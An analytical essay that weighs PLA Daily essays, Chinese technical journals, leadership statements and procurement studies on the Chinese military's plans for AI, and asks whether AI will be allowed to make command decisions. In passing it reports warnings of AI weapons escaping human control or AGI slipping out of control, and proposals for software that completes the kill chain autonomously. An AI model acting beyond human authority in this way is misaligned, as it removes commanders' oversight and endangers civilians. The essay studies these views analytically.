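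Takagi is less exact about dangers. He reports that many articles warn of weapons escaping human control, biased training data, accidental first strikes and battles that move faster than political leaders can think. Others point out that battlefield data are mostly unlabelled and that the enemy will falsify them. He gives no count of these warnings, so his study shows that they were easy to find in 2023, but not whether they outnumbered the promises.

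Some of the promises were extravagant. One argument was that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had outscored over 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. Other authors held that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's limits and is betting on it anyway. This fits the mixture of views he found, although he is attributing to an institution what its newspaper allowed various authors to write. The year he studied was also unusual because it came straight after both the 20th Congress and the release of ChatGPT, which several of the articles discuss.

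### Do outsiders pick the frightening parts?

In the first paragraph of *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an article for the American website Defense One, Bassler and Noon (2021) report that one Chinese author expects Star Wars to "become a reality" and that another expects the fantasies of "mythological fiction" to come true. They also acknowledge there that the writings are "not authoritative". In the rest of the article they mostly attribute ideas to theorists, but they drop this caveat when they write that "the PLA plans" to use every available tool to weaken an enemy's will to resist. They end by doubting whether China is really close to a military revolution, but a reader is more likely to remember the Star Wars prediction.

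Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discuss barriers to building or using it. The concerns in those 59 include insecure networks, poor military data, weak sensors and inadequate testing. Many also express fears that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops. Bresnick says these misgivings contradict some American accounts of Chinese thinking.

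Bresnick found these doubts partly because he chose articles about obstacles. The 59 articles can show what doubts Chinese experts have, but not how common those doubts are. It is more useful to know that 59 of 130 articles, about 45%, discussed barriers at all. Bresnick also treats a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA is weak in it, because authors may be punished for open criticism. This is sensible in a censored literature, but some ordinary advice will be counted as an admission of weakness. Only 20 of the 59 articles were by authors affiliated with the PLA. Most of the others were by defence-industry engineers and civilian academics, so Bresnick can't establish that PLA Daily's essayists share their doubts.

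An earlier CSET study used 58 articles of the same kind, from 2016 to 2020, to examine how experts thought AI would affect military power and stability. Its main finding was that they expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes. The two samples are almost the same size and draw on similar authors. They cover different years, and opinion may have shifted in between, but the research questions also differ, and a study of capabilities will find more optimism than a study of obstacles. Bresnick found "exuberant expectations" in many of the articles he reviewed, too.

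It is fair to accuse readers of bias when they quote the wildest predictions as typical. It would be just as misleading to quote only the misgivings and conclude that the PLA is hesitant, because many Chinese authors urgently want military AI and also distrust it.

### Two headlines from Hong Kong

Newspapers select more severely than researchers do, because a reporter usually has room for one article. In 2026 the South China Morning Post carried two reports by the same journalist, Liu Zhen, that give opposite impressions of Chinese military thinking about AI. The June report was about the danger of AI that flatters commanders. The other, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, covered a PLA Daily commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary described the war as the first in which AI had played a part in the whole cycle of operations,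 from analysing intelligence to assessing the damage. It called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and called a rapid shift to using it in combat "inevitable".

Readers would think the Chinese military was in a hurry to adopt AI or nervous about it, depending on whether they saw only the Iran report or only the June report. PLA Daily's position didn't have to change between the two, since a military that wants to adopt AI quickly has good reason to worry about getting bad advice from it. Sheng and colleagues expressed both attitudes in one essay.

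The headline on the Iran story ends with "PLA Daily says", which is more careful than the June headline about a warning to China's military. But the translation "commentary" could mean either a commentator article or a signed essay, and that difference matters more to the weight of the piece than anything quoted from it.

Both subjects also made good news stories, because one involved a current war and the other an unfamiliar danger with a catchy name. An essay on strategic management "under intelligentized conditions" has neither, but it is more typical of PLA Daily's theory columns.

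### Rare ideas and fair samples

A defence planner might object that typical essays are irrelevant, because planners prepare for what an opponent might do, and a rare idea can turn out to be the important one. Takagi gives the example of German officers who worked out their theory of fast armoured warfare in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive. In 1940 they defeated a French army which, by his account, had more and better tanks but used them to support infantry. The French would have learned little about what was coming from a survey of average military opinion in the 1920s.

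The same article contains the opposite lesson, that how alarming an idea sounds is no guide to whether it will work. Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of air power, argued in the 1920s that bombing cities could win a war by itself. Takagi notes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone. An analyst who quotes a rare proposal from PLA Daily therefore needs a reason other than alarm to take it seriously, such as the author's position, repetition over several years or signs that a unit is trying it out. The analyst should also tell readers that the proposal is rare.

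To find out what is typical, a researcher could start with every theory article, as Takagi did, but cover several years so that one congress or new product doesn't dominate. If that is too much to read, a random sample would be enough. A hundred articles chosen at random from a year's 370 would estimate the share that warn of danger to within about eight percentage points, with 95% confidence. Any keyword search should be in Chinese and include 智能 without its suffix, the terms for unmanned systems and large models, and the letters AGI. Two people should then code each article independently, recording both benefits and dangers, since many articles mention both. They should also mark series, reprints and repeat authors, so that one person's views aren't mistaken for a widely shared position.

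## Checking the essays against doctrine and purchasing records

Even a fair sample of essays shows only what PLA Daily is willing to print. To find out whether the PLA acts on any of these ideas, analysts need sources such as speeches, textbooks, engineering papers and purchasing records, which were produced for other reasons.

*The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025), a study for the German institute SWP, offers one method for combining such evidence. Wirth treats Chinese analyses and media reports mainly as a way to communicate with the Communist Party's leaders or on their behalf. He therefore supplements authoritative and semi-authoritative texts with debates over doctrine and evidence of what units do in the field. To see what units do, he reviewed about 250 Chinese-language sources on exercises. Media outlets praised the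 realism of the training, but most full-scale exercises practised coordination within a single service. Wirth concluded that the PLA still trains too little across services to fight as the joint force its doctrine calls for.

Most of Wirth's evidence about exercises comes from the same censored media, which is the weak point of his work. He accepts that secrecy and censorship rule out a scientifically verifiable study. Still, a reporter praising an exercise also has to mention who took part, and Wirth could use that detail to challenge the praise.

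### Leadership statements

In July 2020, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that intelligentization was now a guideline for the whole PLA, according to *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an article in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics. On 3 November the Party's Central Committee included intelligentization in its proposal for the next five-year plan, alongside mechanization and informatization. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, explained the change in People's Daily on 26 November, describing mechanization as the base, informatization as the leading element and intelligentization as the direction.

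PLA Daily followed on 1 December with an article about what this might mean in practice. It listed five ways of controlling unmanned vehicles, to be introduced step by step: direct human operation, human assistance, human authorization, full autonomy and finally self-adaptation by the machine. The leadership statements that Pekingnology quotes are much less specific. The newspaper's writers were suggesting methods for following a direction the leaders had already set.

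The 2020 guidelines therefore confirm that PLA Daily's essayists, who had been writing about intelligentized warfare for about three years, were working on something the leadership cared about, though they don't confirm any particular proposal. When the military expert Zhang Junshe ranked the three stages for a reporter in March 2026, he was repeating Xu's formula from 2020, so treating Xu and Zhang as two sources would count the same one twice.

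In July 2026 Xi called for the PLA to gradually build an "intelligent military system". A defence ministry spokesman had used what was probably the same Chinese term in November 2020, when he described building such a system as a major trend in world military development. Xi has now made it a task for the PLA, but "gradually" sets no deadline, and the phrase doesn't specify what the system would be allowed to decide.

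### Doctrine and the books that stand in for it

Mattis (2015), in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, suggests judging analysts of the PLA by which of two books they rely on. *Unrestricted Warfare* is famous abroad, but two colonels wrote it as individuals thinking about the future of war. *The Science of Military Strategy* had 35 authors, all researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, which answers to the Central Military Commission. They cleared their text with the relevant PLA departments. Mattis thinks that an analyst who prefers the colonels' book will learn little about how the Chinese military has decided to fight. By this standard, most PLA Daily essays are much closer to *Unrestricted Warfare*.

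The standard is harder to apply to the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, because Mattis was writing about the Academy's 2001 and 2013 editions and the 2020 edition comes from the National Defense University. The university trains the PLA's senior commanders, so its book is stronger evidence than a signed essay. But Wirth names the Academy as the main developer of the PLA's operational concepts, and the shared title doesn't show that the university's book went through the same coordination.

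Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition as a turning point that makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict". In Mayer's reading, the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to delegate them. Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration, gives no page numbers and supports the point about centralized decisions with a 2022 article by the political scientist Taylor Fravel that is missing from the reference list. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, cite the same book for the older idea that success in any domain of war depends on controlling information.

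Wirth contradicts Mayer on the main point. He finds that the latest official strategy documents still describe the expected form of war as "informationised local war", and that intelligentized warfare has not yet become a programmatic formula. The government's 2019 white paper placed it only "on the horizon". His view fits the PLA's dictionary of November 2026, whose expert spoke of informatized conditions. Wirth has the better evidence, but both could be right if the university's book describes future wars while official strategy covers the war that the PLA is preparing for now.

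Neither book is doctrine in the strict sense. In November 2020 the PLA brought into force an "Outline of Joint Operations (Trial)", which sets out how its services should fight together. The PLA has never published the Outline, so outsiders use the books instead.

PLA Daily's essays came before the 2020 book. CNA's sample of articles on intelligentized warfare starts in October 2017, and the newspaper's series on military data ran in autumn 2019. But Xi's 2017 congress speech came before the essays in that sample, and the July 2019 white paper came before the book. Essayists and textbook authors could both have been following the leadership, and some of them work in the same institutions. Evidence of the essays' influence would be an idea that first appeared in an essay, was absent from the speeches and later turned up in the book. Neither Mayer nor Wirth traces such an idea, so a common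 source is the safer explanation.

### Professional journals

Technical journals are useful for testing the essays' bolder claims because engineers write for readers who can check their work. The RAND study by Wang and colleagues covers January 2024 to July 2025 and draws on 16 technical journals, including *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, as well as news coverage and officers' public statements.

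Much of the research concerns the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA Daily printed one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen it. In one, Zeng Haiqing, a major general in the Henan Provincial Military District, wrote of "instant kills". The journal papers address much smaller problems, such as recognizing radar jamming, cleaning up underwater images, planning paths for drone swarms and reducing delays in sensor data. Engineers are doing serious research on the essayists' favourite subject, but they are still working on basic parts of what Zeng describes.

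Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in reports of actual use. PLA units in several regions use AI to manage supplies, but they found only conceptual discussion and no publicized results for AI that speeds up combat decisions or lets machines cooperate. They mention one later test, which state television reported in January 2026, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tried out swarm software on real drones. According to the report, one operator could control more than 200.

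Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Many journals don't provide full texts online, so for some articles they read only abstracts or summaries. They couldn't judge which articles mattered most, and academic research may differ from what units do. Their argument that the journals are representative is also partly circular, because they compiled the list by following leads from one journal to the next, then took its fit with the PLA's declared aims as a sign that it was a good sample.

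That matters most for the topics Wang and colleagues rarely found. They report little discussion of escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and suggest that these may be blind spots. They acknowledge that secret journals or civilian experts may cover these subjects instead. A simpler explanation is that a missile engineering journal is unlikely to publish an essay on escalation. PLA Daily published Rong and Hu's essay on losing control of AGI within the same 19 months. Wang and colleagues themselves quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warn that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention.

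### Purchasing records

An officer can recommend a technology in print without spending anything, but a unit that wants to buy it has to find the money and tell suppliers what it needs. Georgetown's CSET has published three studies of the PLA's purchasing records.

| Published | Period covered | Documents | Number related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | April–November 2020 | Contracts | 343 |
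| September 2025 | January 2023–December 2024 | Notices of contracts awarded | 2,857 |
| February 2026 | January 2023–December 2024 | Requests for proposals | More than 9,000 |

In the first study, *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET found that AI made up about 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded in those months of 2020. The PLA mostly bought AI for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. CSET estimated total spending on military AI at more than $1.6 billion a year.

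*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the military were the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts reported no state ownership. Contract prices were low, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a value, for a total of $535.5 million.

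The rising numbers in the table don't measure growth, because the studies cover different kinds of document and different lengths of time. The 2025 study allows a fairer comparison. Its count for May to December rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16%.

The two later studies also defined AI broadly. They counted anything outside medicine that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, as well as hardware that could support them and the collection, processing or labelling of data. A language model helped sort the documents. Probasco and colleagues admit that some cases are doubtful. In short notices about space, "algorithm" may mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and 目标 ("target") may mean an object that a sensor should detect.

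Their 2026 study has the most detail on what the PLA wants. Units asked for software to combine sensor data and track ships and submarines, for live translation of foreign broadcasts, and for a library of material for making deepfakes. One security request covered more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another unit wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly its own soldiers, for gambling and the use of VPNs, which get around internet controls. The interest in combining data and speeding up decisions closely matches the theory essays, while the gambling checks are more like PLA Daily's news stories about soldiers and their phones.

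Secret purchases are missing from all of these records, and not at random. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes its requests partly to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well in public tenders may move on to invitation-only contracts. A public request for a small software project is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA orders from its main missile builders.

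A tender also doesn't show that the PLA fielded a system. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues don't know which products worked or whether any unit adopted them. Readers can't check the notices, because the notices are no longer online and the study omits citations to protect sensitive material. Its authors do invite questions.

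Even so, purchasing records help with a problem that Mattis identified in 2015. He warned that PLA publications often don't distinguish the capabilities and doctrine the military has from those it wants or plans. Zeng, for example, wrote that intelligent combat systems "can see, understand, learn, and think", which an English reader will take as a description of existing equipment. But a unit that asks for a system in 2024 probably doesn't already have one that it considers good enough.

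### Does the PLA intend to let AI make command decisions?

Versions of this claim appear regularly in English. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat as explaining that intelligentization "seeks to delegate battlefield decision-making to AI". The technology site The Decoder, reporting on the procurement research in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, lists "autonomous decision-making systems" among the things China is trying out. The February 2026 study mostly uses the phrase "decision support systems".

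The claim is hard to test because "command decisions" could mean choosing a campaign's aim, assigning a missile battery to a target, or steering a single drone. "Intends" could also refer either to an order from the Commission or to what a captain hopes will happen.

The leadership statements of 2020 and 2026 contain no answer. The government's 2017 plan for AI, which Probasco and colleagues quote, comes closest. It calls for AI as "a strong support to command and decision-making", which is a lesser role than control.

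If Mayer has read the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* correctly, it points the same way, with AI helping senior leaders decide faster. Wirth's account of how the PLA works makes this more plausible. PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it, but in practice responsibility tends to move to higher levels of command, and officers make operational decisions collectively, even in combat, within a system of Party committees. A machine that decided alone would bypass the committee as well as the commander. However, Wirth also doubts that this system can keep up with fast, complex operations, which is a reason to want machines to do more.

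PLA Daily has published differing views on how much control people should keep. Most of the writers CNA and Takagi studied want people to stay in command, and Lim found that the newspaper repeated that principle year after year. But in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, proposed in PLA Daily that software should compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain autonomously. Five months later, Bu Qigeng wrote in the same newspaper that however good the violin, "what really matters is the skill of the player".

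Gao and Chen call their software a "decision-support system", even though it would assign strike missions by itself. The label therefore doesn't guarantee that a person makes the decision, which weakens any argument based on the wording of purchase requests. The December 2020 article with its five control modes was about operating unmanned vehicles, not commanding a force, so it is less relevant than it looks.

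In the professional literature, Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI models can't take responsibility for actions, so the people using them need to understand their limits and be clear about who is accountable. Other researchers study how software should present options to a commander. Some also study autonomous decision-making, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of this research had reached combat units.

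The purchase requests are mostly for tools to help with decisions, by forecasting political unrest, assisting commanders with planning or matching intelligence reports to a target's location. One request goes further towards automation, for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, but we can't tell from such a request who would approve an attack. The 2021 study found a similar split, with some officers expressing serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons while military laboratories worked on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use.

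Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants these systems partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't assess a situation, understand their orders, make timely decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. An officer with those weaknesses is unlikely to overrule a high-confidence recommendation from a machine, so systems meant to support decisions could end up making them in practice without anyone having intended it.

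Much of the conflict is only apparent, because the calls for human control are mainly about strategy and final authority, while the most ambitious plans for autonomy concern matching weapons to targets and coordinating drones. The evidence supports the conclusion that the PLA is trying to acquire AI to advise commanders and coordinate weapons, and that some of its officers want software to assign strikes on its own. Concluding that the PLA has decided to hand command to AI would take further evidence, something like a regulation allowing software to commit forces without a commander's approval, or reliable reports of units practising this in exercises.
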